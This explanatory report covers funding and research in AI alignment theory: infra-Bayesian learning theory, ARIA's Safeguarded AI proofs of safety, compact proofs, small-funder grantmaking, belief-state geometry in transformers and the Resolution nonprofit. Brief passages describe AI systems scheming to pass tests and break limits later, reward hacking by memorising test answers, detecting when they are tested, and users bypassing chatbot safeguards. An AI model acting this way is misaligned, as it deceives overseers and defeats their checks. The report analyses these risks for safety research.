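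David Matolcsi, who criticised ARC's plan, was also sceptical of this one. His *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though he found it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution. He wrote before the 2025 theorems, which are much stronger but about as far from applying to neural networks as the earlier results.

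Readers of Kosoy's overview disagreed about the agenda's prospects. One suggested that her open problems are among those AI systems should work on if they come to do alignment research. Another thought this kind of theory was overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

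### Who has paid

Kosoy and Appel work together as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. In the undated funding application, Kosoy wrote that they had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from:

- ARIA
- a donor lottery run by Effective Ventures, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, which both paid Kosoy directly

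She didn't say how much each had given. Appel and Kosoy thanked nearly the same supporters in their 2025 paper, but not the Long-Term Future Fund. ALTER, an Israeli organisation, announced a prize for work on the agenda. Aryal and colleagues had separate support from Kairos and SPAR, a research mentoring programme.

Neither Kosoy's list nor the acknowledgements in the 2025 paper mentions Open Philanthropy. This doesn't show that Open Philanthropy turned the agenda down, or even that Kosoy applied for funding. Some of its money may have reached her through its general support for MIRI.

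Kosoy has said that the agenda has more well-defined problems than researchers to work on them. She wrote the application to hire a third CORAL researcher for about a year, but it received no funding.

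## Proofs of safety and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Vanessa Kosoy's theorems cover whole classes of agents and worlds. Other researchers want a proof about one AI system in one setting, checked by a computer before the system acts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call this family of designs "guaranteed safe AI".

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate no longer applies if other drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer through better theory, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within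 a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut that to under 0.4%.

### A proof for a power grid

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A made-up electricity grid shows how they work together. The grid should run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and x is the current error in hertz. Each second a controller makes an adjustment u, while changes in supply and demand add a disturbance d.

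- The world model describes how actions affect the world. Here, the next error is x + u + d, and d can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Here, x must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
- The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

If the controller always removes half of the error, then u = −x/2 and the next error is x/2 + d. If x is within 0.5 of zero now, it will be within 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 a second later, so a grid that starts inside the limits never leaves them. This one-line proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances, including those that no tester would think of.

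A neural network could replace the simple rule. The proof would then have to show that, for every x inside the limits, the network's adjustment brings the error to within 0.4 of zero, which leaves room for the disturbance. Nobody would need to know how the network chooses its adjustments. Proofs are attractive for alignment because a scheming controller could pass every test and break the limits later, but there could be no valid proof that it would stay within them. The proof would have to cover everything the controller can sense, such as the date, in case it behaves differently after a certain day.

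An error in any one of the three parts can defeat the guarantee, even if the other two are perfect.

| Part with the error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A large power station fails, so d is 0.3 | An error of 0.5 becomes 0.55, which is outside the limits |
| Safety specification | The rule covers only frequency | The controller cuts off a hospital to balance the grid, and the frequency stays perfect |
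| Verifier | The program checks a neural controller at 1,001 values of x instead of all of them | The controller misbehaves at a value between two of those |

The grid's model gives a range for d but no probabilities within it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people the same way, because human behaviour is too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable. The proof must hold for everything a person might do within a stated range. The mathematics they cite for this includes work by Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian agents handle ignorance in much the same way. The range has to be wide enough to cover what can actually happen, but a wide range can make a proof impossible. If d could reach 0.6, no controller could keep this grid within its limits, because a single disturbance could break them even when x + u was exactly zero.

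Besides a strict proof, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with enough computing power. They rank world models from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. At level 3, experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 it has been verified against the laws of physics. They rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. The grid's rule would be at level 3 because it is hand-written and covers one limited property. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

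### Is the world too complicated?

Safety is harder to guarantee for a chatbot than for a grid controller, which has a narrow job. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, somebody would have to define harm, then model how people use the advice and what happens to them afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a new molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

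Dalrymple and colleagues still don't think complexity is a decisive objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. All safety methods rest on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit enough to debate. The researchers also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

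This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every important way an action could go wrong, while a dangerous AI only needs one good enough for a single plan to work. The AI's own model might also be spread across billions of weights that nobody can read. The point about explicit assumptions is much stronger, especially for systems like a grid, where engineers already write such models.

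Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that schemes like this may fail for quantitative reasons. Each part might work in principle, and the numbers still might not add up. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how that could happen. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

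(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance that the grid's model is wrong is one in a million each second, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, the chance of an error would have to be about one in three billion each second, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of a whole country's electricity. When the guaranteed probability is near zero, the proof no longer gives much reason for confidence, though the grid won't necessarily fail, since many errors in a model are harmless.

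The proofs may also be too large. Formal verification is often hard even for fairly simple programs. Advocates reply that AI is getting better at writing proofs, and that a proof can be much easier to check than to find. In the grid without disturbances, for instance, the controller halves x every second, so x² falls to a quarter of its value. Checking that one fact is enough to show that the error will die away, without following every possible future. Here x² is called a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, a neural network can learn a Lyapunov function, and a small, trusted program can check it.

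In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for the British programme of that name, Nora Ammann acknowledges that it may be impossible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She considers learned certificates a promising alternative. The proof must also apply to the controller that is actually running, and she lists ensuring this as an open problem when one organisation relies on another's proof.

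### Compact proofs

The grid proof treats the controller as a black box. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to make a proof shorter by using knowledge of a network's internal workings. They studied small one-layer transformers whose task was to give the largest number in a list, and aimed to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

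A network like this that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but a list of ten numbers would have about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

A researcher who understands how the network works can check far fewer cases. Suppose it pays most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. The researcher checks all 2,016 pairs of different numbers and finds that the larger one always gets more attention if the two are at least two apart. If the researcher can also show that the other numbers on the list don't interfere and that the copying works, then the network must be right whenever the largest number is at least two above every smaller one. This is true of 93.9% of the inputs. The proof uses about 2,000 checks instead of 16.8 million runs, but its result is looser, since the network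 may also get most of the close cases right.

These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off that Gross and colleagues studied. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network's mechanism makes proofs shorter. They also used the tightness of the bound to test that understanding, because a mistaken account of the mechanism gives a loose bound. In its 2025 guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy asked for more research on this link.

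The main obstacle was "structureless errors", as Gross and colleagues call them. An explanation never matches a network's weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the leftover differences combining in the worst possible way. If 100 differences could each shift the answer by 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 1, but if they are random and unrelated, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. A network with a safety margin of 0.5 therefore couldn't be proved safe, though it would almost certainly give the right answer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax the worst-case requirement, as the Alignment Research Center does with its heuristic explanations.

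Gross and colleagues couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, and their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They left larger networks and more complex tasks to later work. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued with the method, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of a network after researchers have found them by other means. That may be the method's best use for now, since a proof about picking the largest number can show that a plausible explanation is wrong, even though it won't protect anyone.

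### What ARIA set out to build

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had public money to try out guaranteed-safe AI. He was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes as an AI that would understand the risks of other AI systems and keep them within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped a few successful examples would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Yoshua Bengio, one of his co-authors on the 2024 paper, joined the programme as scientific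 director that August, according to ARIA (2024).

| Part of the original plan | Purpose | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects |
| Platform and interfaces | Software for storing and checking proofs, and for people to review them | £14.2 million planned, for three to six teams |
| Social questions | Who decides what counts as an acceptable risk, and how | Six teams |
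| Machine learning | AI that can write the models and proofs | £18 million planned, for one nonprofit |
| Applications | Trials in areas such as energy and medicine | Nine teams in the first phase |

The figures for the platform come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the information about the nine teams comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

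Many of the theorists listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* work on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA wanted category theory because a real grid mixes things that engineers usually model separately, such as software, physical equipment, random weather and neural networks. The theorists were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of a language that could describe all of these. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases are still based on.

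One of the 22 projects was Kosoy's, through the Israeli organisation ALTER. Another was that of Alessandro Abate at Oxford, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. A later version of ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least 11 of the theory projects as active, including Abate's, and at least seven as closed, including Kosoy's, though the closed projects may have finished as planned.

### The change of course

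In June 2025, ARIA began looking for a successor to its first chief executive, Ilan Gur (ARIA, 2025). That month it also invited bids for the £18 million machine-learning grant, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA had offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals.

ARIA had cancelled the grant by late November, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought commercial AI would soon be able to do much of what the new group was supposed to develop. He told colleagues ARIA would more likely than not reject all the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Gur. The £18 million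 went to the tools instead.

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its trials in areas such as energy and medicine, and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity. It gave a different reason for this in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA now considered false. In her new plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient.

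These reasons have different implications for alignment. If AI can soon write proofs by itself, guaranteed-safe designs become more practical. But if people can get dangerous AI without going through a gatekeeper, even a perfect gatekeeper won't protect anyone from it. Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. Such a firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a water company, but it wouldn't reveal whether the AI that runs the company's own payments is scheming.

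About a decade ago, a DARPA programme called HACMS showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Proofs have usually become much harder as programs grow, and ARIA hopes that AI will change this. It first offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team trying to break it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. It has since given £22 million, 37% of the programme's budget, to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. The work on containing agents bears directly on AI safety, but most of the rest sounds like ordinary software verification with AI doing more of the work.

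Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026. Safeguarded AI now resembles HACMS, though ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning grant before she arrived. That spring Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as its director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. He had led it for almost three years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives three years as the usual term, so the handover isn't a sign of trouble.

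However, ARIA's most recent team list leaves out Ammann and names no programme director. The same page still carries the announcement of her appointment and does not explain the omission. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, also resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

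### From $10,000 to a company

Open Philanthropy came to formal verification through a $1 million grant that Jake Mendel made to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to try to found something ambitious in software verification. Gross had originally asked for $10,000 of computing time, in about late 2024, when Mendel was new to the job.

Mendel was reasonably enthusiastic about the field because verified software helps defenders more than attackers and might reduce "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, if a model has to write a program that sorts lists and is scored on five test lists, it could get a perfect score by storing the five answers in the program. Requiring a proof that the program sorts every possible list would prevent this, provided that the specification is right. If the specification required only that the output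 be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

Dalrymple makes nearly the same argument for ARIA's tools. He hopes AI companies will use them to train models that write proofs, which he considers good for both sides. This training could also speed up AI development more generally, since reliable feedback is useful for training almost any model to program well.

According to Mendel, Gross and Agrawal's company, Theorem, was the first of its kind to get into Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Investors' interest suggests that the company may succeed, but it is not evidence that verified software will make advanced AI safe. Theorem's work is also closer to ARIA's cybersecurity projects than to the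 compact proofs that Gross previously worked on.

Other philanthropic funding for proofs of safety is hard to find. The closest examples are two Open Philanthropy grants to universities. One was for mathematical guardrails at the University of Southern California, and the other, with a less specific purpose, went to Clark Barrett at Stanford, another of Dalrymple's co-authors. Kosoy's other donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded learning theory rather than a verifier. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also combines public and private money.

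### Public and private money

Even with the Stanford grant included, these three Open Philanthropy grants total about $1.55 million, a small fraction of ARIA's £59 million. The sums are poor evidence that the British state believed in proofs of safety, or that Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety, didn't.

A philanthropist has less reason to fund an idea they like when a government is already spending tens of millions on it. Open Philanthropy also had too few people to judge mathematical proposals, which limited what it could fund. Theorem could turn to investors after its first million because companies will pay for software that works. Nobody sells proofs about toy networks, so compact proofs would need grants for much longer.

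ARIA's budget reflects a bet on one director, Dalrymple, who had spent years developing the idea. ARIA gives its directors unusual freedom to follow their own judgement, which also let him abandon an £18 million grant after a few conversations. ARIA's later choices are more informative than the original budget because it made them after the programme had run for a while. It kept paying for the mathematics and expanded the tools, but gave up on the gatekeeper as a route to safe AI in the near future.

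Private donors' views of the work will be clearer when the programme ends. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, but Ammann lists their maintenance after 2027 as an unresolved question. Companies may take over the parts that help them secure software. The languages for describing harm and uncertainty have no obvious buyer, so their future may depend on whether a philanthropic funder thinks they are worth keeping.

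## How smaller funders choose and sustain theory

Theorists who fit neither Open Philanthropy's criteria nor a government programme have mostly relied on three smaller funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. SFF granted about $35 million in its 2025 round. Manifund gave roughly an estimated $6 million that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund $3 million. Together, the three gave about a ninth as much as Coefficient Giving, which gave an estimated $400 million. These figures cover all AI safety, and SFF's also includes other subjects, such as pandemics.

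### Taking turns to spend

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the "S-process" (the S stands for "simulation"), which SFF says its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. "Recommenders" read the applications. For each applicant, they tell a computer program how much they would value the first dollar and how that value changes as the applicant gets more. Tallinn likewise enters how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The program calculates how much each applicant would get, the recommenders discuss the result and revise their numbers, and Tallinn makes the final decision.

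Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, have $40,000 to divide between a theory group and a team that tests models. They put these values on successive sums of $10,000:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, theory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ada, testing | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, testing | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

In a simplified version of the S-process, Ada and Ben take turns directing $10,000 at a time. Ada gives her first $10,000 to the theory group, and Ben gives his to the testing team. Ada values a second $10,000 for the theory group at 8 and a second $10,000 for the testing team at 6, so she picks theory again. Ben picks testing again, so each applicant gets $20,000.

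If Ada and Ben averaged their numbers and funded the highest values first, the testing group would get all the money, because its fourth $10,000 has an average value of 5.5 and the theory group's first has an average of 5. The result also depends on how much Tallinn trusts each of them. If he let Ben direct three times as much money as Ada, the theory group would get $10,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately uses a system that generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite everyone, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That year, SFF recommended $667,000 for a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice.

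The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now divides its recommenders into three tracks and adds an imaginary recommender whose values are the average of everyone's. The results for theory are mixed. In 2024 one track of three people, the Freedom Track, supplied all $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's work on agent foundations. SFF also recommended $74,000 for Simplex, a group with a theory of what neural networks represent, but $69,000 of that came from the imaginary recommender. Apparently several recommenders liked Simplex a little, but none who had money to direct liked it very much.

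### Fund managers and regrantors

The Long-Term Future Fund has a small team of managers who make many modest grants, often to individuals. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report giving $982,469 to 18 recipients, or about $55,000 each. By then the fund had begun accepting applications at any time instead of in rounds. Its grantees include Vanessa Kosoy and Timaeus.

The fund compares grants by expected value, which is the value of a success multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a result worth $10 million counts the same as a certain $100,000. This helps long shots such as alignment theory, though nobody can say with much confidence whether their chance of success is 1% or 0.01%. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* says that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving heavily influenced its methods, so the fund's judgments are less independent of theirs than they may seem.

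Manifund relies on regrantors. In 2025, its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible for theory, where a researcher may be one of the few people able to judge a colleague's work.

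None of the three requires an applicant to match a detailed list of research areas. SFF's 2025 grants to the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, for instance, are general support for the research each leads. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, they would have had to explain how their mathematics applied to language models. Small grants also limit how much money a funder loses on a bad choice.

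### Waiting for the next round

The same freedom leaves researchers with little security. In 2024 Simplex asked for money on Manifund to hire four people for a year. Simplex's co-founder Adam Shai, asked whether SFF had replied, said they wouldn't hear until the end of September. Until then they had $30,000 in "speculation grants", which SFF makes before a round ends, and some seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

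SFF holds rounds only once or twice a year, and its recommenders change. The Alignment Research Center and Simplex were on its 2024 list but not its 2025 list, though they may not have applied. The amount recommended for Eisenstat rose from $103,000 to $593,000. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were from MIRI. Soares had defended agent foundations against Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. SFF doesn't publish who recommended what, but theorists' income depends on who is on the panel.

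Some of the larger sums are also conditional. SFF's $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as physics and biology into AI safety, included a matching pledge of $994,000. PIBBSS would get that money only if it raised the same amount elsewhere by June 2026, so SFF had guaranteed just $20,000.

The funders share money and people. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report lists $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In another year, SFF's total included $9.62 million in grants recommended by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, at Tallinn's request. Evan Hubinger was a Long-Term Future Fund manager and a Manifund regrantor. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, co-wrote Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that year. If Tallinn changed his priorities, several apparently independent sources of money could shrink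 at the same time.

### An observer's beliefs inside a transformer

Simplex's research is an example of what a small early grant can produce. A Lightspeed grant funded the start of the work, and Shai, a neuroscientist who founded Simplex with the physicist Paul Riechers, continued it as an affiliate of PIBBSS. The founders use computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Their first result appeared in April 2024 as a forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

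A simple process from that post emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown moment has to work out where the process is in its cycle. "Belief" here means only the probabilities an ideal observer would assign.

| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
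| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

To get the second row, note that a 1 could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random digit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to being just before the random digit. The general rule for a belief η, written as a row of probabilities, is

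η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

x is the symbol just seen, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix of the probabilities of moving between hidden states while emitting x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit but not for the one after. After "0, 1", the digit after next must be 0, while after "1, 0" it is 1 three times out of four. An observer who kept only the forecast for the next digit would do worse one step later. The theory therefore predicts that a network trained only to guess the next symbol will still keep such beliefs distinct.

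*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction on a process with three hidden states and three letters. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters and recorded its activations, 64 numbers for each position in the text. A linear formula that turned those 64 numbers into three probabilities reproduced the fractal.

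They tested in several ways whether this was an illusion. The pattern formed gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design. A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they matched inputs with the wrong beliefs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

The fractal can't show that the network tracks more than its next guess, because for this process a linear formula converts beliefs into next-letter probabilities and back. Stronger evidence comes from a second process, which emits two random digits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. The distances between the network's representations followed the distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and the distances between the next-digit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the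 researchers could read them only by combining all the layers.

These processes had only three to five hidden states. For real language, Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs to need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them. They also hadn't tested whether the network used the representation to make its predictions.

### From toy processes to language models

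Later work addressed part of this. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden processes. Thirty of the processes were newly designed, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. After thousands of letters, the models predicted well, and the researchers could read the correct beliefs from the models' activations. The best R² for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99.

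The researchers then edited the activations. Inserting the correct belief left the predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse, so the models do seem to use the representation. Some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model. The models' final predictions were typically only as good as a method based on the last three to five letters, although the activations often held enough information to do better.

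*Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which bears on the problem of size, studies transformers trained on exchanges between two agents. If the agents start out unrelated, an ideal observer can keep a separate belief about each. With ten hidden states per agent, this takes 20 numbers instead of the 100 needed to cover every combination of their states. The transformers also kept the two beliefs separate.

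This research is relevant to scheming because a scheming system would have to estimate from its inputs whether it was being tested. That estimate is a belief about a hidden state, and researchers might be able to read it from the system's activations. In these experiments, however, they knew the hidden states in advance and could calculate the right answer. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for ordinary language, and a system's beliefs wouldn't by themselves reveal its goals.

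Simplex found a larger backer in the Astera Institute, a science funder, rather than Open Philanthropy. Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, describes Simplex as an Astera grantee, and Astera's page *Adam Shai* lists Shai as the group's co-lead within its Obelisk programme. The only confirmed Open Philanthropy money is indirect. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up on how attention builds these beliefs, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for one of its authors during an extension of a training programme.

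### Natural abstractions and the remaining agent foundations

Wentworth and Lorell study natural abstractions, the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. If this is true, an AI's picture of the world should contain something close to the human concept of a diamond. One of the difficulties in eliciting latent knowledge was that an AI might not have such a concept.

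They formalize the idea as two conditions on a summary of some data. The parts of the data must be independent once the summary is known, and each part must be enough to recover the summary. For example, the data could be 2,000 tosses of a coin that may be biased, and the summary could be the coin's bias. Once the bias is known, the first 1,000 tosses don't help predict the rest. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. If two observers make the same predictions and both use summaries that meet these conditions, each can work out the other's summary, at least approximately. It is harder to show that the important concepts in a trained network meet the conditions, even roughly.

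SFF has also supported the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and several researchers who continue agent foundations work. In 2025 it recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, mostly as a matching pledge, but by then MIRI worked mainly on policy and public warnings.

| Recipient | SFF, 2024 | SFF, 2025 | Confirmed money from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | $74,000 | Not listed | Support for one co-author of a paper |
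| Timaeus | $343,000 | $276,000 | $1,557,000 in January 2025 |
| John Wentworth | Not listed | $258,000 | None |
| David Lorell | Not listed | $230,000 | None |
| Sam Eisenstat's programme | $103,000 | $593,000 | None |
| James Payor | Not listed | $210,000 | None |
| AFFINE | Not listed | $244,000 | None |
| CORAL (Kosoy and Appel) | Not listed | $140,000 | None |
| PIBBSS | Not listed | $1,014,000 | None |

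"None" means no confirmed grant. It doesn't prove there was no support, since the funder doesn't publish every grant and some of these people may have benefited from its support for MIRI. Without PIBBSS, the 2025 column totals just under $2 million, which is less than 6% of SFF's round and only slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus alone that January.

The field also has its own conference, Iliad. Its organisers announced it in June 2024 and have since announced conferences for 2025 and 2026. Iliad isn't on either SFF list, and no Open Philanthropy grant for it is confirmed.

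### Do large funders follow?

Supporters of small funders often say that these funders find promising work early and that large funders later expand it. Timaeus is the best example. Manifund calculates that its regrantors' early stake in Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million, which is 53 times the original amount and more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting. But this calculation values an early grant by the size of later ones, so it shows skill at predicting what funders will like, which may not be the same as finding theory that works.

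Manifund's own list of its six best regrants gives only modest support to the claim. Timaeus and the newsletter ChinaTalk later got money from Coefficient Giving, but Apollo Research had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before the regrantors gave anything. Of the six, only Timaeus works on alignment theory.

Among the theoretical programmes that the three funders supported early, a rough count looks like this:

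| Programme | Later support from a larger funder |
|---|---|
| Singular learning theory at Timaeus | Open Philanthropy |
| Computational mechanics at Simplex | Astera |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | ARIA, for one project that has since closed |
| Natural abstractions | None confirmed |
| Eisenstat's programme | None confirmed |
| Payor's research | None confirmed |

Open Philanthropy later funded one of the six, and larger funders of any kind funded three. The true rate is probably lower, because programmes that failed after a single small grant are much harder to find. On the other hand, most of the 2025 grants are too recent for anyone to know what will follow. The small grants also didn't necessarily lead to the larger ones. SFF recommended a grant to Timaeus within months of the Manifund grants, and might have done so without them.

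The stronger argument for small funders is that they support researchers who have little yet for a large funder to assess. Simplex had no published results when it received its Lightspeed grant, but about a year later it had an experiment that others could repeat. Wentworth and Lorell may need much longer, and SFF grantees have to win funding again each round.

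## The $160 million grant to Resolution and the plan to automate theory

Until 2026, most alignment theorists worked alone or in small groups that relied on one grant after another. In June that year, researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a much larger nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after learning that a friend had just started a software verification company with the same name.

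Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. Its other founders include Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which has merged into Resolution, and Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of AISI. At launch, the organisation aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million.

Coefficient Giving offered slightly more, committing $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant, and it is about 11 times what the funder gave MIRI in general support.

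After a couple of months, Resolution had an office and nearly 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It was looking for an operational co-founder, whose job would include raising about ten times as much money. In July, Irving and his co-authors released a corrected version of a paper on debate between AIs, though he had done that work at AISI.

### The argument for automating theory

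In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that AI companies now train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise stronger ones, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this might work. But all the evidence comes from models that people can still check, and he sees no strong argument that the same methods will work for superintelligence.

Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but when they then trained it to write poetry too, it would write racist poems. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving also mentioned later experiments in which training on some kinds of good behaviour improved others. Good behaviour sometimes fails to carry over to new situations, but whether it will fail at the step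 to superintelligence is still a guess. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, made the opposite guess when he and Irving discussed it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

Resolution next claims that AI can now do some of the research. It cites the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and the recent disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. Resolution treats the disproof as settled, though its announcement gives no details of how anyone checked it. Resolution also says the system behind such successes runs by itself on a large set of well-defined problems, so a few successes don't show how often the system is right.

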